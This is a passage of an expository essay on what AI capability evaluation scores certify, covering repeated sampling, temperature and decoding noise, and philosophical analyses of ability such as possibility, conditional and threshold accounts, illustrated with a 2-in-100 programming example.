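# What capability evaluations certify about AI ability: possible outcomes, repeated sampling and the best prompt

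## Models, attempts and what a score is taken to show

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, as opposed to what it usually does. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, regulators increasingly ask for them, and companies consult the results when considering whether to give a model some of their work. Most of the tests produce a score, the share of tasks or attempts on which the model succeeded. People then conclude from the score that the model can pass the bar exam, for example, or that it cannot write malware. Whether the score supports such a conclusion depends on which of several meanings of "can" is intended.

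Suppose an evaluator asks a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, to write a function that meets a given specification. The evaluator runs the model on this task 100 times. Each run is one attempt, which starts with the prompt (the input text) and ends with a finished program. Automatic tests score each program, and two pass while 98 fail. The evaluator must then decide whether this result shows that the model can solve the task.

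"Yes" is correct if the question is whether the model can produce a solution at all. It has produced two, and someone with the patience to run many attempts and a test suite to sort them would probably get a working program. "No" is correct if the question is whether to hand over the task once and rely on the result, because that plan fails about 98 times in 100. "Sometimes" describes how often the model succeeds. It is closest to what the evaluator saw, but it explains little about the cause, since a guesser with fifty options and a skilled programmer with a faulty keyboard could both score 2 in 100. Philosophical accounts of ability differ in much the same way. Some tie ability to what is possible, some to what would happen if the subject tried, and some to a stable property that comes in degrees.

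A stricter definition does not remove the problem, because someone still has to choose a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes a model's reasoning, sorts tasks by the model's probability of solving them. It separates tasks where this probability is practically zero from those where it reaches a threshold, δ, that distinguishes stable capability from "lucky guesses". δ can take any value above 0 and up to 1. The model in the example has the capability if δ is 0.01 but not if it is 0.5.

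### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, and the model's core function then computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A formula with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

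pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the evaluator chooses. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next position until the output is complete.

At temperature 1, three candidate tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the highest-scoring token is chosen more often. Raising it to 2 gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A program hundreds of tokens long requires hundreds of such draws, and one unlucky draw near the beginning can commit it to an approach that will not work. The probability of any complete program is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model's chance of solving the task is the sum of these products over all the programs that would pass the tests.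 In the example, that sum is probably near 0.02 for this prompt and temperature.

At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. In theory all 100 attempts would then produce the same program, so the evaluator would count either 0 successes or 100, even though the model and the task are the same as before. The earlier result of 2 in 100 does not determine which count it would be, because that depends on whether greedy decoding happens to produce a program that passes.

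In practice, one prompt can yield different outputs even at temperature zero, depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch with others (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). Computers round their results, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the last digits, and when two tokens are almost tied, a changed digit can change which one ranks first. Rounding is only part of the explanation, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab. The calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but a user's prompt is grouped with different prompts each time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may also replace the model behind an unchanged name, in which case repeating the test measures a different model.

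How much this numerical noise matters depends on the use. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* treats it as large enough to invalidate a test protocol that ignores it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise across several chip types, batch sizes and models, and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. It concludes that differences between models' benchmark scores are more likely to come from their underlying probabilities or the length of their answers than from the noise. The noise matters most to people who set the temperature to zero and treat a single attempt as the model's definitive answer.

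### The parts of an evaluation

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a careful vocabulary for evaluations in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Their example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Nobody can test this ability of interest directly, so an evaluator needs an operationalisation construct, a decision about what will count as exercising the ability. Kevin could be asked to judge a set of vases, for example, or to list the features that reveal a forgery. If he judges vases, each vase is a query. The success condition is the standard for getting a query right, which here means that Kevin's verdict matches what the evaluator already knows about the vase. The background conditions are everything else about the situation, such as the light in the room, the time he gets and whether he may pick the vase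 up.

In the programming example, the ability of interest might be writing programs to a specification. The construct is a collection of specifications with test suites, the query is the one specification that the model received 100 times, and the success condition is that every test passes. Background conditions include the temperature, the time limit and the wording of the prompt. A query differs from a prompt because an evaluator can present the same specification to the model in many ways. Harding and Sharadin use the term prompting strategy for the rule that turns a query into the model's actual input.

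A score can misrepresent the ability at any of these points. If all the vases are from the Yuan dynasty, Kevin's results apply to Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are similar. Success conditions can also be faulty. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at a coding task after an update, but it had only changed how it formatted its code, and the scoring couldn't handle the new format. Some of the 98 failures might also be scoring errors, and the only way to find out is to read the programs.

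The example also has only one query, so a hundred attempts at it reveal a good deal about this task but very little about programming. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test items. It treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since ambiguous wording or chance in generation may have caused the failure. The same caution applies to a single solved item.

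### What counts as the model

To say what a language model can do, we need to know what counts as part of the model, which is not obvious. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and its parameters (the numbers that training sets). The background conditions include the tokeniser, the temperature, the method of drawing tokens, the instructions that a company inserts before the user's first message, and the filters that screen the output. Harding and Sharadin draw the line here because it fits how people work and talk. Evaluators vary these conditions and still regard themselves as testing the same model, and people don't normally make claims about what GPT-4 can do on one particular set of chips.

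They concede that the choice of what counts as part of a model is largely a convention. Their rule is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of the model may count. When the scaffold (the software that supplies tools, memory or a sequence of steps) becomes very elaborate, they prefer to call the result a new model.

Suppose an evaluator adds a scaffold that lets the model run its program, read the error messages and revise, and successes rise from 2 in 100 to 60 in 100. If the scaffold is a background condition, there is one model, and the first test understated what it can do. If the scaffold is instead part of what is being tested, there are two systems with different abilities, and the first result is still true of the first system. The data fit both descriptions equally well, so the choice has to depend on the purpose of the test, which is often enough to settle it. A developer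 that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download can't control what scaffolds others will build, so it has to consider what the bare model could do with any of them. A customer who buys a finished product gets one fixed combination of model and scaffold, and needs to know what that combination can do.

Readers of a result therefore need to know both which system was tested and how it was run. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity conditions, such as its architecture, parameters, name and version, from its operational context, which covers settings, tools, hardware and the budget of tokens or queries. Outsiders often cannot find out the operational context of a commercial product. A chatbot may call an external search system without showing this to the user, and Harding and Sharadin regard such hidden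 scaffolding as a serious hindrance to evaluation.

### Tendency, performance and occasion

A failed attempt can have causes other than a missing ability. One is propensity, which is how likely a model is to do something in given circumstances, whatever it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. The bias leads it to make poor assignments, although its assignments are optimal when those factors are absent. More practice at scheduling would not fix this. In the programming example, the model might have declined to write any code in half of its attempts, and those failures would reflect its tendencies more than its skill.

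*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities by what makes behaviour change. Capabilities show in how success varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum, and propensities show in how behaviour varies with incentives, such as hints that somebody is monitoring. More capability never reduces success, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a timid chooser and a reckless one both miss the best option, even if they are good at arithmetic. In their experiments, estimates of capability and propensity together predicted success on tasks better than either did alone, which is some evidence that the distinction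 is useful.

Performance can also change while competence stays the same. In poor light Kevin's results get worse, but he has not lost his ability to spot forgeries. Harding and Sharadin give a similar example for language models. Mirchandani and colleagues changed how the puzzles in a test called the Abstract Reasoning Corpus were split into tokens, and scores improved significantly. Harding and Sharadin take this to show a change in the method of drawing out the ability, not in the ability itself. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, applies a similar distinction to how evaluators report results. The percentage of mazes that a system solves depends on which mazes the tester chose, while the largest size of maze that it reliably solves should stay the same if the tester swaps in easier ones.

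The remaining distinction is between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She still has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability because she is in no position to serve now. The entry adds that a general ability may be more or less local: a player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court has the ability, but over a narrow range of conditions. Similarly, a model that solves a task only under one peculiar prompt has a very local ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model behind a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the specific ability in that deployment.

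Whether "ability" is the right word for a model is open to dispute. In the encyclopedia's usage, only agents have abilities, though a glass can have dispositions. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents. They note that people already describe artefacts as able to do things, and they think the philosophical tools apply to models well enough for the purpose.

### Who relies on claims about ability

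Developers write safety frameworks, documents that tie precautions to what their models can do, and for these they need to know the worst that anyone could get out of a model. If the task in the example were to write a working cyberattack, 2 successes in 100 would be alarming, since an attacker can keep trying and may need only one. Harding and Sharadin accept that the required reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities, success in a single situation may be cause for concern.

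Regulators have to write rules that apply to many companies' models, and they often worry about what people can do with those models. "Inexperienced programmers are able to create malware using this model" may be true even if "this model can create malware" is false, and Harding and Sharadin treat the two as separate claims. Testing the model on its own addresses only the second claim. Regulators are also interested in propensities, or what a model tends to do, and Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that the European Union's code of practice for AI refers to them.

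Buyers want to know whether a system will do their own work, in their own workplace, nearly every time. For them, 2 successes in 100 attempts is a failure unless checking the output costs almost nothing. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) tries to help such buyers by estimating each system's capability on eight dimensions instead of giving it a single score. A buyer can also be satisfied with much less than general ability. Harding and Sharadin suppose that Kevin has merely memorised a large number of vases and their labels. An auctioneer who handles only those vases could employ him to detect forgeries and be satisfied with the results, although Kevin could not judge a vase he had never seen.

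## Ability as a possible outcome

If a model writes 2 working programs in 100 attempts, an evaluator may conclude that it can solve the task because solving it is one possible outcome of running the model. One standard philosophical account of ability makes this reasoning precise. The philosopher David Lewis in 1976 and the linguist Angelika Kratzer in 1977 proposed, in effect, that S can do X if S's doing X is compatible with the relevant facts about S and its surroundings. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, calls this the existential analysis because it requires only that a suitable possibility exist.

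Philosophers usually state this idea in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. The speaker holds certain facts about the actual world fixed, and the worlds that share those facts count as accessible. "S can do X" is then true if S does X in at least one accessible world. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, borrows an example from Kratzer. "Hydrangeas can grow here" is true if hydrangeas grow here in some world with the same soil and climate as ours, even if nobody has ever planted one here.

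### Which facts stay fixed

Whether someone can do something depends on which facts are held fixed, as Lewis showed with an example about himself in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). He wrote that an ape can't speak Finnish but that he can, because nothing about his larynx or nervous system rules it out. He still advised against taking him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he had never learned the language. If that fact is held fixed too, he can't speak Finnish. The two statements about Lewis don't conflict, because more facts are held fixed in the second.

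What a language model can do also depends on which facts are held fixed. If an evaluator fixes the parameters, the exact prompt and a temperature of zero, only one output is possible, apart from numerical noise, so the model can solve a task only if that output solves it. Raising the temperature to 1 makes many more outputs possible, and varying the prompt or giving the model tools adds others. Two people may therefore agree about every measurement but disagree about whether the model can solve a task, because they are holding different facts fixed.

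Some philosophers find this flexibility suspicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the analysis may be right about how people use "can", but that it would still be odd if an agent's abilities depended on the interests of whoever was talking about them. Schwarz replies that the analysis is not meant to identify what an ability consists in. A pianist's ability rests on finger dexterity, coordination and muscle memory, and other possible worlds are only a convenient way of describing what those features allow. A model's ability would likewise rest on its parameters, whatever the evaluator has in mind. This defence seems fair, but it gives the evaluator no guidance on which facts to hold fixed.

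Kratzer later let norms and goals narrow the possibilities too. In Schwarz's example, someone who says "I can't come to the party; I have to look after my children" could walk to the party, but only by neglecting a duty. A chatbot's "I can't help with that" may use "can't" in the same sense. If so, it reflects a rule that the developer trained into the model, and an evaluator who records it as an inability has misread "can't".

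The possibility view still has defenders. *Nihil Obstat* (2025), a conference abstract, proposes that people are able to do something if and only if they might do it, where the kind of ability determines how tightly "might" is restricted.

### Two versions for AI models

Harding and Sharadin call one version of this analysis orthodox, and suggest that people who work on machine learning already have it in mind. On the orthodox analysis, a model is able to do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably does it across queries. This would explain why evaluators keep trying when a model fails under one prompt. Another prompt or sampling method may still bring reliable success, and the model needs only one such set of conditions to count as having the ability.

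Under this definition, a good set of conditions only has to be possible, but the model has to succeed repeatedly under those conditions, which goes beyond possibility. A weaker version drops the need for repeated success, so a model can do X if it does X in at least one possible attempt. On the weaker version, the model in the programming example can do the task, since it has solved it twice. On the orthodox version the question is still open, because the evaluator's prompt doesn't produce reliable success but another prompt might.

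People rely on the weaker version when they post a single impressive output as proof of what a model can do. Technical definitions tend to be stricter. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities from one model to another, counts a capability as present if the model's average performance over a range of queries and prompts is significantly above a baseline and stays there when the wording changes slightly. The paper still recognizes capabilities that are only possible. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening in the model's internal calculations) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training first. The weaker version also conflicts with the definition in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, which requires a consistent pattern.

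### One lucky throw

The philosopher Anthony Kenny raised two objections to the existential analysis in the mid-1970s, and both apply to AI with little change. One concerns a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in his life.

1. If ability is possibility, then people are able to do whatever they actually do, because the actual world shares all its own facts and is therefore accessible.
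2. The player hits the bullseye.
3. The player is not able to hit the bullseye.
4. So ability is not possibility.

Kenny added a case closer to a test score. He was never sure how to spell "seize", so he guessed, and got it right about half the time. He held that each time he got it right, he spelled the word correctly although he couldn't spell it.

A defender of the analysis could keep possible worlds and give up premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to K, a weak system of modal logic (the formal theory of possibility and necessity). In K, something can happen without counting as possible, because the actual world need not be accessible from itself. But "accessible" can then no longer mean "shares the relevant facts with our world", the meaning that made the analysis attractive.

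Mandelkern prefers to separate general from specific ability. He writes that everyone agrees one bullseye doesn't show a general ability to hit bullseyes, so the only real dispute is whether the player was able to hit it on that throw. Premise 3 is obvious for general ability and debatable for specific ability, while premise 1 is plausible only for specific ability. A single solved task would then show, at most, that the model was able to solve that task on that attempt.

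Schwarz thinks instead that "can" has a weaker and a stronger reading. Maisy stands in front of a safe and doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. She can dial those digits, and dialling them opens the safe, so she can do something that amounts to opening it. Schwarz calls this effective ability. She lacks the stronger, transparent ability to open the safe, because she doesn't know what she would have to do. Transparent ability requires an accessible world in which she opens the safe because of a decision that gives her good reason to believe she will open it, assuming that opening it is in her power at all. The hopeless darts player has the effective ability to hit the bullseye but not the transparent one.

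How this applies to language models depends on whether they know anything. In the 2021 blog post *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz treats an elevator as having only effective abilities, since it isn't the kind of thing that has knowledge. If language models are like elevators in this respect, only the weaker reading applies to them, and a lucky success is enough to show ability. If they have something close to knowledge, the stronger reading also applies, and an evaluator would have to find out whether the model had good grounds for expecting its answer to be right.

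Mandelkern's seminar notes, *Ability vs. control* (2024), trace the two readings to how we list the available actions. Lucie faces 100 buttons. Button 77 disarms a bomb and the rest detonate it, but she doesn't know which is which. If her options are "push 1", "push 2" and so on, one of them certainly disarms the bomb, but if they are "disarm the bomb" and "don't", she'll probably fail at the first. We could likewise list a model's options as particular strings of tokens or as tasks, and it is much easier to conclude that a model can write a proof if we list strings.

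Mandelkern also has a positive argument that success shows ability, based on judgments about probability. Susie, a small child, throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in 1,000 throws. He thinks the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm is obviously 0.1%. If ability required control, the chance should be zero, because Susie certainly has no control over where the dart goes. He adds that the chance that people are able to do something never seems lower than the chance that they try and succeed. We should expect this if trying and succeeding implies being able, since no statement is more probable than what it implies.

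Perhaps people who answer "0.1%" are only reporting the chance that Susie will hit the bullseye. To rule this out, Mandelkern describes Ginger, a basketball player who makes 10% of her free throws and has a 20% chance of being sent into the game to take one. The chance that she makes a free throw is 2%, but the chance that she can make one still seems to be 10%. His evidence is his own intuitions and an informal poll, so the argument won't persuade anyone who interprets the questions differently.

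Mandelkern recognises that the same judgments count against the existential analysis. There is almost certainly some possibility in which Susie hits the bullseye, so the analysis puts the chance that she is able to hit it near 100%. He therefore prefers to analyse ability in terms of what would happen if she tried. In the programming example, the existential analysis implies that the model was able to solve the task on all 100 attempts, because the same outputs were possible each time. On the simplest analysis in terms of trying, if the model tried each time, it was able to solve the task on the 2 attempts that succeeded and unable on the other 98. Before the next attempt, we should say there is about a 2% chance that it can.

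Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* keeps the existential analysis and adds a presupposition, a condition that must hold for "S is able to do X" to be either true or false. In every accessible world where S does X, some state of S must be causally sufficient for doing X, given suitable background circumstances. An expert darts player's intention to throw is sufficient for a hit if no gust of wind interferes and nobody pushes her, but a beginner's isn't, because chance helps to determine where the dart lands. The presupposition also fails for a fair lottery, which would explain why it sounds equally wrong to say that a ticket-holder is able to win or that she is unable to.

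Santorio's condition doesn't mention agency (his examples include steel that is able to withstand 100 tons of pressure), so we can apply it to a model without deciding whether the model is an agent. But random sampling makes the condition awkward to apply. If the background circumstances include the random draws, then the model's parameters and prompt are sufficient for every success, given those draws, and even lucky successes count. If the background circumstances don't include the draws, a model that solves a task 99 times in 100 fails the condition, as does one that solves it once. An evaluator could excuse very unlucky draws, like gusts of wind, but would then have to decide how many to excuse, which amounts to choosing a threshold.

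### The red card

Kenny's other objection concerns a choice between two outcomes.

1. If ability is possibility, then anyone who is able to do A or B is able to do A or able to do B, because a world in which someone does one or the other is a world in which he does A or a world in which he does B.
2. Given a pack of cards, Kenny is able to pick, on request, a card that is either red or black.
3. He is not able to pick a red card on request, nor a black one.
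4. So ability is not possibility.

Switching to a weaker logic doesn't help, since premise 1 holds even in K. In 1988 the logician Mark Brown proposed analyzing ability using sets of possible worlds instead of single ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this approach, an agent has to succeed reliably across certain nearby worlds. Kenny gets a red-or-black card in all the relevant worlds, but a red card in only some. The proposal blocks the objection by building reliability into the analysis, as the orthodox version for AI does when it requires success across queries.

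Mandelkern rejects premise 3. If Alice draws a card blind, the chance that she can draw a red one seems to be 50%, but it would be zero if she were plainly unable to. He thinks one of the claims "she can draw a red card" and "she can draw a black card" is true, but we can't assert either because we don't know which. Santorio discusses a similar case of a darts player who always hits the board but can't control which half. He concludes that "she is able to hit the top half" is neither true nor false.

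Multiple-choice tests have the same structure as the card case. A program that picks at random among four options is always able to give one of the four answers. By premise 1, it is then able to pick the correct one, whatever the question. It could also answer all 100 questions on a test correctly, with a probability of 4⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so on the existential analysis it is able to get a perfect score. Testers avoid this conclusion by comparing a score with the 25 correct answers that guessing would produce on average, but this comparison relies on frequencies, which the existential analysis does not consider.

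### A model that emits random tokens

Harding and Sharadin illustrate the problem with an extreme case, an imaginary model called UNIFORM. It ignores its input and picks every token at random, with the same probability for each token in the vocabulary. Whatever a good language model writes in response to a prompt, there is a possible attempt in which UNIFORM writes the same thing.

Ordinary language models share this feature. The exponential function in the softmax formula is always greater than zero, so at any temperature above zero every token has some probability, and so does every string that fits within the output limit. The exceptions are truncation, a sampling rule that discards all but the most probable tokens, and rounding in real software, which can turn the tiniest probabilities into zeros.

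With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM picks the right token with probability 10⁻⁵, so it produces a given 20-token answer with probability (10⁻⁵)²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per attempt. If it had made a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, it would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ attempts, and the chance that at least one produced the answer would be about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁴. Even if 10²⁴ different 20-token wordings counted as correct, the chance per attempt would be only 10⁻⁷⁶. The chance of producing a given 1,000-token proof is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ per attempt.

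None of these numbers is zero, so on the weaker version UNIFORM can write the proof. It can also write every other proof that fits within its output limit, including proofs that no human has found. The weaker version also makes comparisons between models meaningless. With untruncated sampling, all models that share a vocabulary and an output limit can produce the same strings. A strong model run with greedy decoding can give only one answer to each prompt, so UNIFORM counts as able to do more than the strong model. I think these consequences rule out the weaker version as an account of what capability evaluations are for.

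Schwarz discusses a very similar program in his blog post, and he is less sure. The program takes in a text and outputs a genuinely random string. His account suggests that it can translate *War and Peace* from Russian into English, and also that people can jump 30 metres into the air, since quantum mechanics gives this a non-zero chance. He adds that someone who tries to jump has a non-zero chance of staying on the ground, but nobody infers that people can't jump 10 centimetres. "Oddly, the probabilities seem to matter," he writes.

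The orthodox version handles UNIFORM better, because UNIFORM doesn't respond to prompts and so no prompt will make it reliable at writing proofs. But the definition still has gaps. Harding and Sharadin count the random seed, the number from which software generates its "random" draws, among the background conditions. If evaluators may choose a new seed for every query, and there are enough possible seeds, some choice of seeds would make UNIFORM right every time. A 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, far too few to cover 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers, so a program with such a seed almost certainly can't produce the 20-token answer. Whether UNIFORM "can" answer would then depend on the length of the seed, which isn't what people mean when they ask what a model can do.

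Another difficulty is that Harding and Sharadin put no limit on prompting strategies, so one strategy could be to write the correct answer into the prompt. A model that merely copies well would then reliably "solve" every problem that someone has already solved. This is one of their own reasons for rejecting the orthodox analysis.

### What the repairs add

Schwarz considers excluding worlds that contain quasi-miracles, Lewis's term for remarkable events with a low probability. The random program would then be able to produce a particular string of gibberish but not the translation of *War and Peace*. But two strings of the same length are equally probable, and whether one is remarkable depends on the observer. Schwarz sees no good reason why the program should be able to produce one and not the other.

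A probability floor avoids this difficulty because it treats equally probable outcomes alike. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* sets a threshold for stable capability and a much lower bound, ε, for statistical impossibility. Any realistic value of ε excludes UNIFORM's proof. But the floor has to apply to success on the task, not to individual strings. Suppose a capable model writes a text of 1,000 tokens and gives each token it chooses a probability of 0.9. The probability of that exact text was 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so a floor for strings would imply that the model could not write it, even though it did. The floor should instead apply to the total probability of all outputs that meet the success condition, which requires someone to decide which outputs meet it.

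Floors also change the logic of "can". With a floor of 0.05, the model in the programming example is unable to solve a task that it has solved twice, so success no longer implies ability. With a floor of 0.6, someone who draws a card blind is able to draw a red or black one (probability 1), but is not able to draw a red one (0.5) and is not able to draw a black one (0.5). Kenny described both patterns. His examples suggest to me that people often have reliability in mind when they talk about ability, and a floor builds reliability into the account. Mandelkern would object that Susie falls below any serious floor, so the chance that she is able to hit the bullseye should be zero, yet people say it is 0.1%. But his argument is about specific abilities, so an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do in general can accept it and still use a floor.

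A limit on the number of attempts can help set the floor. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. On the programming task, where p is 0.02, 100 attempts give about an 87% chance of success. For UNIFORM and its 20-token answer, a trillion attempts give a chance of 10⁻⁸⁸. Someone who can make 1,000 attempts and wants an even chance of success needs p to be at least about 0.0007. The floor therefore depends on the number of attempts and the desired chance of success. The drawback is that the floor falls whenever computing gets cheaper, even though the model hasn't changed, so "can" describes what somebody with certain resources can get out of the model.

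A budget is also of little use without a verifier. Maisy's safe is a reliable verifier because it opens only for the right combination. With ten digits and ten seconds per guess, she could try every combination in about 3,200 years. A mathematician who collected UNIFORM's outputs would need a proof checker to pick out the correct proof, because the possible outputs also include every flawed proof of the same length. Finding the proof would then depend almost entirely on the checker, and UNIFORM would contribute nothing that a list of all possible strings would not.

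Neither a floor nor a budget rules out success by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asking for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer nearly every time, so it clears any floor, but it hasn't shown that it can add. If it is told instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, it is right about one time in ten, which doesn't show that it can add either. They also cite McCoy and colleagues, who studied how BERT, an early language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers found that BERT owed much of its success to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when they built examples in which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

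To exclude coincidences, an evaluator has to know why the model succeeded, and in particular what it would have answered if the numbers or sentences had been different. The evaluator can't learn this from the mere fact that the model could output "57". Excluding coincidences also rules out UNIFORM, whose proof would have nothing to do with the question, and the prompt that contains its own answer. The floor is still needed, because a model that really adds but garbles most of its answers isn't succeeding by coincidence when it gets one right, and we might still hesitate to say that it can add.

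The ban risks circularity. If a success is non-coincidental only when it comes from exercising the ability, we have explained ability in terms of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about possibility analyses in general, since the restriction they depend on may itself refer to what is in the agent's power.

### When one occurrence is enough

Some claims about ability need only a single success to be true. Schwarz's example is "Usain Bolt can run 100 meters in 9.58 seconds". The sentence was true even though Bolt ran that time only under specific conditions and had little control over hitting that exact time. Mathematical proofs are similar in that one proof accepted by a proof checker establishes the theorem, however many earlier attempts failed.

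The possibility view is most convincing for harms. Some outputs are harmful in themselves, such as an insult to the user or a revealed password, and they need no verifier or skilled user to do harm. If a model produces such an output in one conversation in a million, and people hold 100 million conversations with it every day, it will happen about 100 times a day. An average score would hide this. Instructions for making a weapon are different, because somebody has to recognise the correct version among the faulty ones before it becomes dangerous, so the budget and the verifier matter again.

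Even here, a low probability matters because it is multiplied by a large number of occasions. UNIFORM could also reveal any password, but the probability is too low to worry about. Taking single occurrences seriously therefore means setting a very low probability floor, which depends on how many people will use the model and how bad one occurrence would be.

The possibility view does have one advantage over views that require a minimum success rate. Santorio observes that "S is unable to do X" seems to imply that S won't do X. On the possibility view this always holds, because whatever happens was possible. It can fail if ability requires a minimum success rate. For example, if a developer calls a model unable to do something harmful, and means only that it does so in fewer than 1% of attempts, the model could still do it nearly 1,000 times in 100,000 attempts. Readers of a safety document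 will probably take "cannot" to mean "will not", so a developer who has a minimum rate in mind should state it.

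## Ability as success when the model tries

*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) argues that ability is more than possibility, using examples like the following. It is possible but unlikely that Susie, the child who throws darts wildly, will hit the bullseye on her next throw. It is also possible but unlikely that in the next minute she will say "The world is everything that is the case", the opening line of a difficult philosophy book. She speaks English, so she can certainly say the sentence, but it is much less clear that she can hit the bullseye. The difference is that she would say the sentence if she tried to, but she might miss the bullseye even if she tried to hit it.

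On the simplest conditional account of ability, S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried to. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a version in 1912 for the sense of "can" that matters to free will, with "chose" in place of "tried". According to *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle 2023), later philosophers preferred "tried" because people do some things without choosing to, and sometimes choose to do something they are able to do but fail.

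The conditional account is attractive for evaluations because it distinguishes between failing at a task and not attempting it. If a model declines to write a program, a plain success rate counts the refusal as a failure. On the conditional account, the refusal is no evidence about the model's ability either way, because it doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded if it had tried.

### People who would succeed but cannot try

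The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer published the best-known objection in the 1960s. In Lehrer's example, someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy, but he has a pathological aversion to red candy and can't try to take a piece. If he tried, he would succeed, since the bowl is within reach and his arm works. The simple account therefore implies that he can take a piece, but he can't. Mandelkern and colleagues mention a variant about Len, who can't take a walk because he is in a coma. If Len tried to take a walk, he would have to be conscious, and then he would succeed.

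The simple account also wrongly denies some abilities. When a skilled golfer tries an easy shot and misses, we may still say that he was able to make it. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and disturb it. The golfer case matters more for evaluations, because the simple account implies that a model was unable to solve a task whenever it tried and failed, even if it rarely fails.

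In 1967 Chisholm tried to handle cases like Larry's by adding the condition that nothing in the circumstances is sufficient to cause the person not to try. Kittle replies with the case of Kasumi, who doesn't know that she has been entered in a prize draw. There is a 0.01% chance, still undetermined, that someone will phone to tell her she has won a car. If she tried to claim the car she would get it, and nothing rules out her trying, but before the call it isn't in her power to claim it. Chisholm's condition would be even weaker for a language model, because random sampling leaves almost every output with some probability, so hardly anything would be sufficient to stop the model from trying.

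### Adding an available action

Mandelkern and colleagues propose a different repair, the act conditional analysis. On this analysis, S can do X if and only if there is some action A, practically available to S, such that S would do X if S tried to do A. A doesn't have to be X. David would breathe normally if he tried to work on a paper, so he can breathe normally. The golfer would have made his shot if he had aimed to the right of a certain tree, to allow for a gust of wind, so he was able to make it.

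An action is practically available, roughly, if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing X or of not doing X. Usually, the person must know that the action would have that result. In a case like Lucie's with the 100 buttons, Lizzie doesn't know which button turns on a falling plane's autopilot, so she shouldn't say "I can!" when the crew asks for help. Someone who knows which button it is might still say that Lizzie can do it and just has to press the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore distinguish a subjective reading of "can", which depends on what the person knows, from an objective one, which depends on all the relevant facts.

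On their view, Larry can't take the candy because his phobia means he couldn't reasonably decide to take it. Kittle answers that people can have phobias without realising it. Suppose Larry doesn't know about his, so he thinks it over and reasonably decides to take a piece, but then finds that he can't even try. Taking the candy was available by the definition, and he would have succeeded if he had tried, so the repaired account wrongly implies that he can take it. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, use a similar case, in which a therapist has misled the phobic person about her own condition. They accept that the objective reading avoids this counterexample, because the phobia is among the relevant facts, but object that the account then presupposes which actions a person is able to try.

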